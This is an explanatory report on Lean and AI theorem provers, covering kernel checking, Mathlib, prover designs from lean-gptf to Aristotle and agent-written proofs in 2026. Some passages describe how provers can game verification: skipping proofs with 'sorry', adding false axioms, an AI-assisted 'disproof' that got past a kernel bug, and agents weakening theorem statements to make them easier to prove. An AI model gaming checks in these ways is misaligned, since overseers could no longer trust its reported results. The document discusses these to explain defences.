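# Lean as the platform for AI theorem proving, and Leonardo de Moura's views on serving AI systems and human users

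## What is Lean, and what does it give a machine that is learning to prove theorems?

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant, which is software that checks definitions, theorems and proofs written in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura started it in 2013, when he was a computer scientist at Microsoft Research. Mathematicians now use it to check research, and most machine-learning systems that write formal proofs write them in Lean. When Lean won a programming-languages award in 2025, the citation called it "the de facto choice for AI-based systems of mathematical reasoning", and de Moura repeats that line in his slides *Lean* (2026).

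A formal proof spells out every step, including those that a journal proof leaves for other experts to fill in. As the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the checking goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and takes so many steps that in practice only a computer can do it. Before AI could help, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

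### A proof in four steps

In his talks, de Moura repeatedly introduces Lean with the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. The proof takes one line on paper: if n = 2k + 1, then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is also twice an integer plus one.

In Lean the word "odd" needs a definition before anyone can use it: `odd n` means that there is a natural number k with n = 2k + 1. The theorem then reads `odd n → odd (n * n)`, where the arrow stands for "implies". The proof consists of four tactics. A tactic is a command that changes the proof state, and the proof state is the list of goals still to prove, with the hypotheses available for each. The slides that de Moura used in spring 2026 display the state after every tactic. In ordinary notation it develops like this:

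| Tactic | Hypotheses after it | Goal after it |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | n is a natural number | if n is odd, then n × n is odd |
| `intro` | n and k are natural numbers; n = 2k + 1 | n × n is odd |
| `simp` | the same | there is an m with (2k + 1)(2k + 1) = 2m + 1 |
| `exists` | the same | (2k + 1)(2k + 1) = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 |
| `lia` | | no goals left |

The `intro` step assumes that n is odd and unpacks the assumption, which yields a number k and an equation. Lean's simplifier, `simp`, then replaces n with 2k + 1 and the word "odd" in the goal with its definition. The goal is now to show that a number m with a certain property exists. The `exists` step supplies 2k² + 2k, which logicians call the witness, leaving an equation with no unknown in it. Both sides multiply out to 4k² + 4k + 1, and `lia`, a procedure for integer arithmetic, proves it.

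Only the third step requires an idea. If a student or a language model had offered 2k² + k, Lean would have accepted the step, because any natural number is a legal candidate. The goal would then have become an equation that is false for k = 1 (9 on the left, 7 on the right), and the mistake would have shown up one step later, when `lia` failed.

When no goals remain, Lean must still check the proof. The tactics have been assembling a proof object, a single expression in Lean's logic that contains the whole argument. For a claim that a number with some property exists, this object is essentially a pair consisting of the number and a proof that it has the property. Lean passes the object to the kernel, the small part of the system that checks every finished proof. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* state the consequence that matters most for AI, which is that the soundness of the result does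 not depend on the tactics being correct. Even if a tactic contains bugs or consists of a neural network's guesses, the worst it can do is produce an object that the kernel rejects.

De Moura's slides also include an incorrect proof that 3 is odd. It uses 2 as the witness, which would require 3 = 2 × 2 + 1, when the right witness is 1. Lean rejects the proof at once, with a message that the equation is false. In this case the tactic detects the error and nothing reaches the kernel.

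### State, moves and verdict

De Moura likes to describe proving theorems in Lean as a game, and the comparison explains why it appealed to machine-learning researchers. The proof state is like the board: a short text that contains everything relevant to the next step, so a model can take it as input, much as a chess program takes a position. A proof written in English has no equivalent, so at each sentence the reader has to work out what the author has proved and what is left to prove.

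Tactics are the moves, but unlike chess moves, there is no finite list of them, because `exists` takes any expression. They also vary greatly in strength, from applying a single lemma to running a whole decision procedure. Stronger tactics can make search easier by shortening proofs. If a model tries ten tactics at every state, there are 10,000 possible four-step sequences and 10⁵⁰ possible fifty-step sequences. De Moura makes this argument for `grind`, a powerful tactic he developed with Kim Morrison, saying that the search tree shrinks dramatically when one step replaces fifty.

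The third ingredient is automatic checking. Lean accepts or rejects a finished proof regardless of who or what wrote it and how confident the accompanying explanation sounds. Developers can therefore let a model attempt many problems and train it on the proofs that pass, or use acceptance as the reward in reinforcement learning, without human graders. In his slides, de Moura calls machine-checkable proofs an "unfakeable evaluation metric".

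That is nearly right, but it needs two qualifications. The first is that a user can easily cheat by skipping a proof with the command `sorry` or adding a new axiom, even a false one. The checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore includes having Lean list the axioms a proof depends on and accepting only the three standard ones. Skipped proofs also show up in that list.

The other concerns the kernel, which is itself a program. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. The Lean developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). In *Why is it all in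 the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against Lean's design. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through, and he compared stored proof objects to a spare car, towed on a trailer, that breaks down along with the first. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, gives a counterexample of sorts. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a security-focused AI to find further mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

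Since then the defences have improved. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it will not accept a contradiction, though the compiler that builds it could still have bugs. Its developer, Joachim Breitner (2026), describes in *Riemann con leche* how people used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

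### Mathlib

The odd-square theorem needs almost nothing beyond arithmetic, but research mathematics needs thousands of earlier results, which in Lean come from Mathlib, the community's library of formalised mathematics. If a proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, to take Hales's example, the author cites it from Mathlib instead of proving it again. In October 2026 Hales put the library at nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. These counts are loose measures. Rothgang notes in *Introduction to Mathlib* that many of the theorems and definitions are automatically generated, and when van Doorn (2025) announced in *2 million* that Mathlib had passed two million lines, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that he had heard over 300,000 of them were blank.

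Mathlib gives a prover, meaning an AI system that produces proofs for Lean to check, both lemmas to cite and examples to learn from. Each tactic in a Mathlib proof records what a competent person did in a particular state, so even the four-line proof above yields four training examples. The files contain the tactics but not the states. Researchers can recover the states only by running Lean, and they have built special tools to do this.

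AI systems have begun to produce more Lean code than people have. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alone is over five times the size of Mathlib. Mathlib has human reviewers, though, and most of the generated code has not been reviewed by people. Rothgang counts 60 Mathlib reviewers, including 28 maintainers who can accept contributions.

### What the kernel cannot check

Review matters because the kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement, and a reader has to judge whether that statement expresses what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example. It defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and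 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would be noticed, because Lean should never accept a proof of a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove than the intended one are more troublesome. Lean's conventions make them possible, because 1/0 equals 0, and so does 0 − 1 in the natural numbers. These conventions are convenient and standard among theorem provers, but a familiar-looking formula can mean something slightly different from what the reader expects. During training, a prover earns the same reward for proving a flawed statement as for proving the intended one.

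OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. By Xena's count, 290 theorems in these papers come with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

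Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its final theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of mid-November, the Xena post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the classification. According to the post, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

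De Moura acknowledges in his slides that although AI will write proofs and even draft specifications, a person still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it is the intended one. He calls the statement the "trust anchor". Comparator, a judge for Lean proofs that he presents in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides the work the same way. A person writes the theorem with gaps in it, and the solver fills the gaps. Comparator cannot detect whether the person wrote the wrong theorem.

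### From Z3 to the Lean FRO

De Moura worked on fully automated proving before he turned to proof assistants. Microsoft hired him in 2006 to build what became Z3, a solver that takes a logical formula and, without human guidance, searches for values that make it true or proves that none exist. Z3 became a standard component of software-verification tools, but de Moura (2025) writes in *The Making of Lean* that its proofs were unstable and opaque and that it scaled badly. With Lean, he tried to combine automated proving with interactive proving, in which a person guides the proof. The name came from his wish for something smaller and simpler than Z3.

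The early versions of Lean had few users. De Moura told Gigante (2026), in *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, that Lean 2, which he published in 2015, had perhaps thirty. Lean 3 followed in January 2017 and attracted mathematicians. At a programme in Cambridge that summer, Hales proposed a database of precisely stated theorems and said he would build it in Lean. Buzzard, who watched the talk remotely, later became one of Lean's best-known advocates. Mathlib moved into its own repository the same year, under the community's control.

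These users most liked being able to write new tactics for Lean 3 in Lean itself. To extend this idea to the whole system, de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich, who had contributed to Lean since his student days, began rewriting Lean in its own language in 2018. Lean 4 compiled itself in October 2020. They also fixed problems in the syntax and semantics, so files written for Lean 3 no longer worked. That had seemed acceptable at the start, when Mathlib had 40,000 lines, but by the time Lean 4 was ready it had more than a million. People predicted a lasting split like the one between Python 2 and Python 3. A translation program did part of the work but could not handle Mathlib's tactics, so de Moura hired Mario Carneiro and Kim Morrison to port those. The community completed the move to Lean 4 in July 2023.

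The rewrite matters to AI researchers because it lets outsiders extend Lean in Lean itself. In a proof assistant written in C++, someone who wants a new tactic may have to learn C++, understand the system's internals, and then either persuade the maintainers to merge the change or keep a private copy of the system. In Lean 4, the parser, the tactic framework and most of the rest are ordinary Lean code. A user can write a metaprogram, meaning a Lean program that inspects or extends Lean, with the same data structures that the developers use, and share it as a library. A metaprogram can read the current goal, send it to a language model and try the tactic that the model returns. Mathlib's contributors have written about 50,000 lines of such extensions, including `linarith`, a popular tactic for linear arithmetic. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind says in a testimonial on the Lean website that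 Lean's extensibility and verification were key to AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover.

De Moura told Gigante that he originally made Lean extensible so that users could improve it without him, because he was the only person at Microsoft working on it full-time. Extensibility also carries a risk, since the Collatz exploit was possible only through metaprogramming. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but De Moura called the idea misguided. He argued that an attacker can get around any restriction outside the kernel, so the kernel itself has to reject bad input.

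OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Microsoft's leadership in August 2022, and de Moura recalls that within a few months everything was about AI. There was also an economic downturn, and Microsoft cancelled the position it had planned for Ullrich. De Moura left Microsoft in March 2023 and joined Amazon Web Services (AWS) a few weeks later. That August, he and Ullrich launched the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a nonprofit with a five-year term that develops Lean with philanthropic money. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* reports a $5 million gift from the foundation's sister organisation, Simons Foundation International. De Moura says in the same piece that Lean was a research project before the FRO, and that its growing community had come to expect a product.

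The FRO had 20 engineers by May 2026. According to de Moura (2025), in *The Lean Theorem Prover and the Formalization of Mathematics*, it must become self-sustaining by August 2028 and turn into a Lean Foundation. De Moura is the FRO's chief architect and also works for AWS, which is a patron of the FRO. Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, introduces him as a vice president and distinguished scientist at AWS. The timeline in the Lean FRO's *About* lists a first donation from Harmonic, a company that builds AI provers, in February 2026. It also lists the largest single donation in the organisation's history, from Amazon's automated-reasoning group, in July.

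## How have AI provers used Lean, from lean-gptf to Aristotle and general agents?

In every AI prover built on Lean, a model writes Lean code, Lean checks it, and the result guides the next attempt or becomes training data. The designs differ mainly in how much the model writes before Lean checks it. Early provers wrote one tactic at a time, later ones wrote complete proofs, and by 2026 general coding agents were editing whole projects.

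### One tactic at a time

*Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) presented lean-gptf, a language model with 837 million parameters that reads a proof state and suggests tactics. A search program keeps a queue of unfinished proofs. It takes the most promising one, gets tactics from the model, runs each in Lean, discards those that cause errors and adds the new states to the queue. It stops if it has not found a proof after 512 rounds or ten minutes.

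The model learned from human proofs, which were scarce, and a large model soon memorises a small dataset. Han and colleagues got more training data from the same proofs by using the proof objects that Lean had built from the tactics. They trained the model on nine tasks drawn from these objects, such as restoring a hidden part, predicting the next lemma and naming the theorem. In the odd-square proof, the hidden part could be the witness 2k² + 2k. On 3,071 Mathlib theorems held out from training, the extra data raised the success rate from 32% to 48%. A search that tried a fixed list of tactics, with no model, proved 10%.

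Those figures probably overstate the model's ability. Mathlib often has near-identical theorems next to each other, and a random split can put one in the training data and its neighbour in the test set. Han and colleagues also ran a stricter test on 2,807 theorems that Mathlib gained in the five weeks after they collected their data, and the model proved 37% of them. But many of these theorems were trivial. The one-word tactic `refl`, which proves statements that are true by definition, proved 12% of the new theorems but only 1% of the original test set.

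lean-gptf did not learn from its own searches. Meta's system did, as Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) describe in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*. Their search also takes account of the fact that a tactic can replace one goal with several. Induction, for instance, leaves a base case and an induction step, and the proof is complete only when both are done. To prove a goal it is enough to find one tactic that works, but a tactic works only if all its subgoals can be proved.

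A part of the model called the critic estimates the probability that a goal is provable, and the search values a tactic by multiplying the estimates for the subgoals it leaves. A tactic that leaves two subgoals valued 0.8 and 0.5 has a value of 0.4, so a tactic that leaves one subgoal valued 0.45 looks slightly better. Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity that the subgoals succeed or fail independently. If the same missing lemma would settle both, the true probability could be as high as 0.5.

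In each round, the search picks a partial proof, the model proposes tactics for its open goals, Lean runs them, and the program updates the values back to the original theorem. Meanwhile, the model learns the tactics from successful proofs, and the critic learns to give 1 to proved goals and 0 to dead ends. In a simpler test environment of mathematical identities, training the model on only the shortest proof of each solved goal raised success from 41% to 78%.

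The usual test for such systems was miniF2F, a set of 488 formalised competition problems split into validation and test sets. HyperTree Proof Search solved 41% of the test problems with 64 attempts at each, up from 35% before it learned from its searches. The 42% in the paper's abstract is for miniF2F-curriculum, whose statements the model had practised on. Three years later ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 99.6% of the test problems, so miniF2F was no longer much use as a benchmark.

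Both models relied on memorised lemma names. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) introduced a toolkit for connecting models to Lean and a prover, ReProver, that looks lemmas up. Given a proof state, ReProver retrieves a few relevant lemmas and definitions from Mathlib and then writes a tactic with them as input. It proved 51.2% of its test theorems, a modest gain over the 47.6% it proved without retrieval. Training took only five days on one GPU, whereas Meta's longer runs had used well over a thousand GPU-days. At that time, the small specialised model was clearly better than GPT-4, a large general model that proved 29.0% with no training for the task.

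### Learning from accept or reject

Math problems in ordinary language are much more plentiful than human-written proofs in Lean, so Google DeepMind used software to translate millions of these problems into Lean and trained AlphaProof on them. According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, AlphaProof learned to find proofs through reinforcement learning, like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. For the hardest problems, it kept training during the test by generating millions of variants of the problem and learning from them.

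At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, using several days of computation, and its companion AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they were the first AI system to reach medal level, scoring 28 of 42 points, one point below the threshold for gold (Google DeepMind, 2024).

In 2025 the leading open systems wrote whole proofs instead. Checking only whole proofs gives a sparse training signal, because a proof that fails in its last line gets the same zero reward as one that is wrong throughout, and a model cannot learn much from a theorem it never proves. The Chinese company DeepSeek addressed this in DeepSeek-Prover-V2 by splitting theorems into subgoals. A general model wrote a plan in Lean that stated each intermediate claim and left its proof as `sorry`. A smaller prover filled the gaps one by one, and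 the assembled proofs became training examples. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it did not. De Moura reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 88.9% on miniF2F.

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a model, trained with the same reward, that writes lemmas before the main theorem. Lean can check each lemma separately, so even when an attempt fails, the program stores the lemmas it proved, shares them between attempts and concentrates on the others. During training, the prompts also contained error messages, failed attempts and summaries of earlier attempts, which taught the model to repair proofs and so saved a lot of sampling. With repairs, Seed-Prover solved one problem from the 2022 Olympiad within a budget equivalent to at most 256 complete proofs, whereas it needed 8,192 without them.

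On the hardest problems, Seed-Prover begins with about 5,000 conjectures, such as the guess that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each one, and after some days it has several thousand facts, from which it selects a few hundred for the main proof. ByteDance reports that Seed-Prover solved 121 of 155 past Olympiad problems and 331 of 657 in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems on which the previous best was 86. It was much weaker in combinatorics, solving 30 of 100 problems on a dedicated test.

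### Aristotle

Harmonic, which later donated to the Lean FRO, went back to searching one step at a time. Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a model with more than 200 billion parameters that reasons in ordinary language before it proposes a step, usually one tactic or a few. As in Meta's system, proving a goal takes one successful step and a proof of every subgoal that the step leaves. Aristotle picks the most promising step and then works on its hardest subgoal, to find out early whether the step will fail. It also tries to prove the negation of each goal, so that it can stop working on false goals. When two routes lead to the same proof state, Aristotle merges them.

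A second system plans the proof. It writes an informal proof, breaks it into short lemmas, translates their statements into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages. The search then attempts the lemmas. If the theorem is still unproved, the planner checks which lemmas were proved and revises the rest. Between rounds, Harmonic can retrain the model on its own attempts at the problem to specialize it.

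At the 2025 Olympiad, Aristotle solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. People translated the six problem statements into Lean, and Aristotle formalised everything else. One informal draft for problem 4 confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. The draft read smoothly, but the argument failed in Lean, and Aristotle repaired it during formalisation. Outside competitions, Aristotle worked on a few chapters of Terence Tao's analysis textbook, which has a Lean version. It found four exercises that were false as written and gave counterexamples.

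Aristotle and Seed-Prover reached a similar level in the same summer, although Aristotle builds proofs step by step and Seed-Prover writes whole proofs. Harmonic's paper notes that both reason informally, break problems into lemmas and train on feedback from Lean. These shared methods seem to have mattered more than how much code the model writes at once.

### Did every medal-level Olympiad system use Lean?

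In July 2025 two AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language rather than Lean. De Moura was therefore wrong when he wrote in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* in February 2026 that every major AI reasoning system with medal-level performance at the Olympiad had used Lean. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the Olympiad's coordinators graded Gemini Deep Think's solutions and gave them 35 of 42 points. OpenAI announced the same score for a general reasoning model that used no tools. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes on his blog, three former medallists graded its proofs.

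De Moura's slides from May 2026 contain a narrower claim: "Every medal-level IMO AI with formal proofs uses Lean." This is true of the three systems he lists, AlphaProof, Aristotle and Seed-Prover, but all three teams used specialized programs outside Lean for geometry problems. ByteDance, which built Seed-Prover, says it did so because Lean's support for geometry was insufficient. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof itself earned 21 of its team's 28 points.

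The same slides correctly credit Seed-Prover with a silver medal, but de Moura has elsewhere credited it with gold, as does Harmonic's paper. ByteDance's research team, ByteDance Seed (2025), reported a certified score of 30 points in *ByteDance Seed Prover Achieves Silver Medal Score in IMO 2025*: full marks on problems 2 to 5, two points on problem 1 and none on problem 6. The team finished problem 1 after the deadline, and the abstract of its paper counts five solved problems, which may explain the confusion. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) adds that a newer version later proved the first five problems in 16.5 hours, which would have earned 35 points in the competition.

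The correction matters because it separates using Lean to teach models to solve problems from using it to check their proofs. A model can evidently learn to solve Olympiad problems without Lean, but without it OpenAI and DeepMind still needed human graders. Harmonic stressed this difference in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, where it announced that its proofs needed no human checking.

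### General models with Lean as a tool

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) criticises both older designs, because step-by-step provers call Lean too often and whole-proof models too rarely. Its own model works as an agent, meaning that it runs tools in a loop, and calls Lean once per lemma. ByteDance still trained this model specially for Lean. A month later a team from Project Numina and several universities got by without such training. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, gave Lean tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the model, the agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a competition for university students. Liu and colleagues also compared the lengths of the proofs:

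| System | Problems solved | Lines of Lean for A1 | Lines of Lean for B6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 10 | 45 | 280 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | 631 | 2,594 |
| Axiom's prover | 12 | 556 | 862 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | 365 | 1,820 |

Aristotle's proofs are by far the shortest, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its step-by-step search. The general agent solved as many problems as the best specialised system, with a budget of about $50 for most problems and about $1,000 for the hardest, A5.

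Claude and Lean needed help from other models to achieve this. With the Lean tools but no help from other models in finding an informal proof, the agent solved only four problems. Liu and colleagues then added a tool in which one copy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes a proof in ordinary language and another looks for errors, for up to 20 rounds, which raised the total to 11. For A5, they had a separate agent work on the key lemma, with hints from GPT-5.2. Most of what the basic agent lacked was therefore mathematical ideas, which models that were not using Lean could provide.

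Lean let the agent look up the goal at any point in a file, read errors, try several tactics in parallel and search Mathlib for existing lemmas. Without this information, a model has to guess the proof state from the code and may cite theorems that nobody has proved. lean-gptf had also received proof states and errors from Lean, but Claude used them without being retrained on them. They entered its context and affected its next edit. Lean's kernel still accepted or rejected the final proof.

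An agent can also use this feedback to correct its plan. Liu and colleagues used the agent to formalise a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, with a mathematician and a Lean expert guiding it. They produced over 8,000 lines in less than two weeks of intermittent work. The agent followed a list of intermediate lemmas and revised the list when Lean revealed a gap. Sometimes it noticed that a statement was false and changed it. This is useful for a draft, but an agent that may edit the theorem can also make it easier to prove.

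De Moura's favourite example is zlib, a widely used compression library that his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert to Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for inputs under a gigabyte. It had no special training for proofs and little human guidance. De Moura concludes that the platform, rather than AI capability, is now the barrier to verified software, specifically how informative its feedback is, how strong its automation is and how large its library is. The example does show that special training is unnecessary. But his conclusion about the platform goes too far, at least for mathematics, because Numina's agent went from solving four problems to 11 with the same Lean and better ideas.

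Agents have since moved on to research. *Lea* (2026) reports that LeanMarathon, a system of four coordinated Codex agents (Codex is OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code), has proved 258 lemmas for seven research-level targets. Other systems formalise entire papers. *Paper2Lean* (2026) explains that the difficulty is keeping definitions, theorems and proofs consistent over a long document, which a prover that works on one theorem at a time never has to do.

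### Famous theorems in 2026

By autumn 2026, teams of agents were producing proofs that no person would read line by line. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came in September. Axiom followed in October with the classification of finite simple groups, whose published proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

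Both theorems already had human proofs, but the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had none. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks, as the Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Human referees could not have read 17 million lines even in a year. A second version, posted on 25 November, has only 76,000 lines, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that it also passes verification.

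Even an automatic check takes some effort for a proof this large. When Anthropic asked the writer of the Xena post to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Publishing without Lean code also has risks. Three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which came with Lean code, have been retracted because of a sign error.

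Work on other famous problems has not got that far. Even the proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in algebraic geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

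## How do AI researchers get data out of Lean and run proofs in it, and who maintains the tools?

A prover needs software that connects its model to Lean. Before training, this software extracts data from proofs that people have written. During training and use, it sends the model's tactics or proofs to Lean and returns the results. AI researchers have mostly built these tools themselves, often for a single project. The Lean FRO did not announce a plan to ship one with Lean until 2026.

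### Extracting training data

Lean files often lack the full names of the lemmas a proof uses, as well as the proof states. In `rewrite mod_self`, for example, `mod_self` is short for `nat.mod_self`, the lemma that dividing a natural number by itself leaves no remainder. Lean works out the full name from the context, but a model that looks up lemmas needs the full name too.

The training data for lean-gptf came from two tools for Lean 3. One of them, lean-step, extracted proof objects, which was relatively easy because Lean stores them and a metaprogram can read them. Lean does not store proof states, so Jason Rute, who co-wrote the lean-gptf paper, built lean_proof_recording to capture them. It inserted logging code into Lean's tactic system, parsed the source files with an improvised Python program and reconstructed the proofs from the logs. In *What is the AMI project's vision for AI in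 Lean?*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat site, Rute (2022) likened the tool to a Rube Goldberg machine and said he was proud of it and horrified by it. New versions of Lean tended to break it, and he had stopped maintaining it.

LeanDojo, the toolkit that Yang and colleagues released in 2023, could use export functions that Lean had gained by then. To trace a repository, it first maps which files import which. Lean then processes every file and exports its syntax tree and the proof state before and after each tactic. Lean could not export the full names of lemmas, so LeanDojo patches the elaborator, the part of Lean that fills in what an author leaves implicit. The patched elaborator records the full name behind each short one and where the lemma is defined. LeanDojo uses the patched Lean only to extract data and checks proofs with the ordinary version, so a mistake in the patch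 could corrupt the data but could not make Lean accept a false proof.

The first LeanDojo benchmark has 98,734 theorems from 3,384 Mathlib files. Their proofs contain 217,776 tactics, 59% of which use at least one existing lemma or definition. A proof can cite only lemmas and definitions that come earlier in its own file or from files that it imports. ReProver used the map of imports to limit its search to these, which on average were 33,160 of the library's 130,262, or about a quarter. A later benchmark for Lean 4 has 102,514 theorems.

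In Lean 4, extraction is much easier. Rute called an early experiment by Daniel Selsam "remarkably simple" compared with his own tool. A recent option is *Lean Scout*, from the Mathlib Initiative. (The Initiative launched in September 2025 with $5 million from Alex Gerko, who also funds the FRO.) Developers add Lean Scout to a project as a dependency, and one command then extracts every tactic, along with the goals before and after it, the constants that appear and the position in the file. They can also set it up to publish a new dataset whenever the project changes. Timothée Lacroix, who worked on Meta's prover, had asked in Rute's thread for an official, versioned dataset from Mathlib, and Lean Scout at least lets anyone make one themselves.

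### Four ways to run Lean from a program

In October 2024 Mert Ünsal (2024) asked the Lean community, in *Interacting with Lean 4*, for the best way to get feedback from Lean automatically. Rute replied that the options were too varied for one to be best, and he described four:

| Route | Typical use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run Lean on a file from the command line | Testing large models on benchmarks | Slow, because Lean starts afresh each time |
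| Call the model from a metaprogram | Tactics that suggest the next step to a user | No access to the text of the file, not even to the current proof |
| Use the language server, the process that gives an editor Lean's errors, types and proof states | Editor plugins | Hard to use, and the program has to track positions in the text |
| Build a new program from Lean's own parser, kernel and interpreter | Custom servers or modified versions of Lean | Requires expertise in Lean's internals |

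The boundaries are blurry, as Rute acknowledged, and several popular tools combine a metaprogram with parts of Lean's own machinery.

The command line works well for checking whole proofs but is wasteful for searching for one tactic by tactic. One user in the thread posted a short script that adds a tactic to a file, runs Lean on the whole file and reads the remaining goals from the error message. Each new tactic requires another run from the beginning, so Lean would execute 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 tactics for the four-tactic proof about odd squares. For a fifty-tactic proof it would execute 1,275, even if the model never made a mistake.

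OpenAI's lean-gym, for Lean 3, solved this problem by keeping Lean running. A Python program sends a tactic, receives the new proof state and can return to any earlier state in the search. But lean-gym did not reproduce a theorem's surroundings exactly, and it rejected 21.1% of the correct human-written proofs that Yang and colleagues gave it.

The cause was the way lean-gym handled names. Lean groups names into namespaces, and a theorem inside the namespace `buffer` can write `read` when it means `buffer.read`. lean-gym opened the namespace but did not put the theorem inside it, so Lean no longer gave priority to `buffer.read` and resolved `read` to an unrelated `read` from another file. In reinforcement learning, a model that found one of these wrongly rejected proofs would have received no reward. LeanDojo runs its own code as a tactic at the theorem's original place in the file, where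 names keep their meaning, and it rejected only 1.4% of the correct proofs.

Meta had dealt with the same problem by brute force. According to Lacroix, its private interface kept Lean's complete parser state for every Mathlib theorem in memory, which took 45 minutes to prepare at startup unless the team used an internal checkpointing tool. The interface also ran the kernel's type checker on individual tactics, because a faulty tactic could make a goal disappear and the error would otherwise be caught only when the kernel rejected the finished proof. Lean crashed often, and Lacroix had given up looking for the causes. He just restarted it and lost the searches in progress. His team stayed on an old version of Lean because they were not Lean experts and found it hard to keep up.

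### What a check costs

Many researchers working with Lean 4 used the REPL (read-eval-print loop), a program that accepts Lean code piece by piece and returns messages and proof states. Ünsal reported that checking one machine-written theorem statement took about half a second. At that speed, 10,000 checks take about 83 minutes on one process, or about 78 seconds if split evenly among 64 processes.

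Lean takes longer on real proofs than on Ünsal's statements, which had `sorry` in place of a proof and so left it almost nothing to run. His 7-billion-parameter model wrote a proof step in about 10 milliseconds, so Lean was 50 times slower than the model. In Rute's experience, the language model is usually the bottleneck. Both accounts can be right, because a much larger model that reasons at length before writing any Lean may take minutes per attempt.

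Loading files and their imports takes much of the time. Oliver Dressler, who was writing a Python wrapper for the language server, tested it on random Mathlib files. Opening them one at a time took roughly five to eight seconds each, but once a file was open, the server could answer about 180 requests for proof states per second. Project Numina built a server that reduces this loading by keeping copies of Lean running with common imports already loaded. It sends each new proof to a copy with the right imports and spreads the work over many processors.

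Ünsal found LeanDojo extremely slow to start on a theorem because it had to trace the code first. *Pantograph* (2024), a paper from Stanford University, presents an alternative written entirely in Lean 4, with a Python interface. The tool bypasses the language server and is designed for programs that search a tree of possible proofs, as AlphaZero searches a tree of moves.

Such a program should be able to choose which goal to work on next, but goals are not always independent. For example, to prove that some natural number x satisfies 2x + 5 ≤ 10, Lean can leave x undecided and produce two goals, one to supply x and the other to prove the inequality. Choosing x = 3 turns the second goal into 11 ≤ 10, which is false, while x = 2 turns it into 9 ≤ 10, which is true. Meta's interface separated goals only if they shared no unknowns. Pantograph lets the program choose the order even when goals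 share an unknown, and it keeps track of the connection between them.

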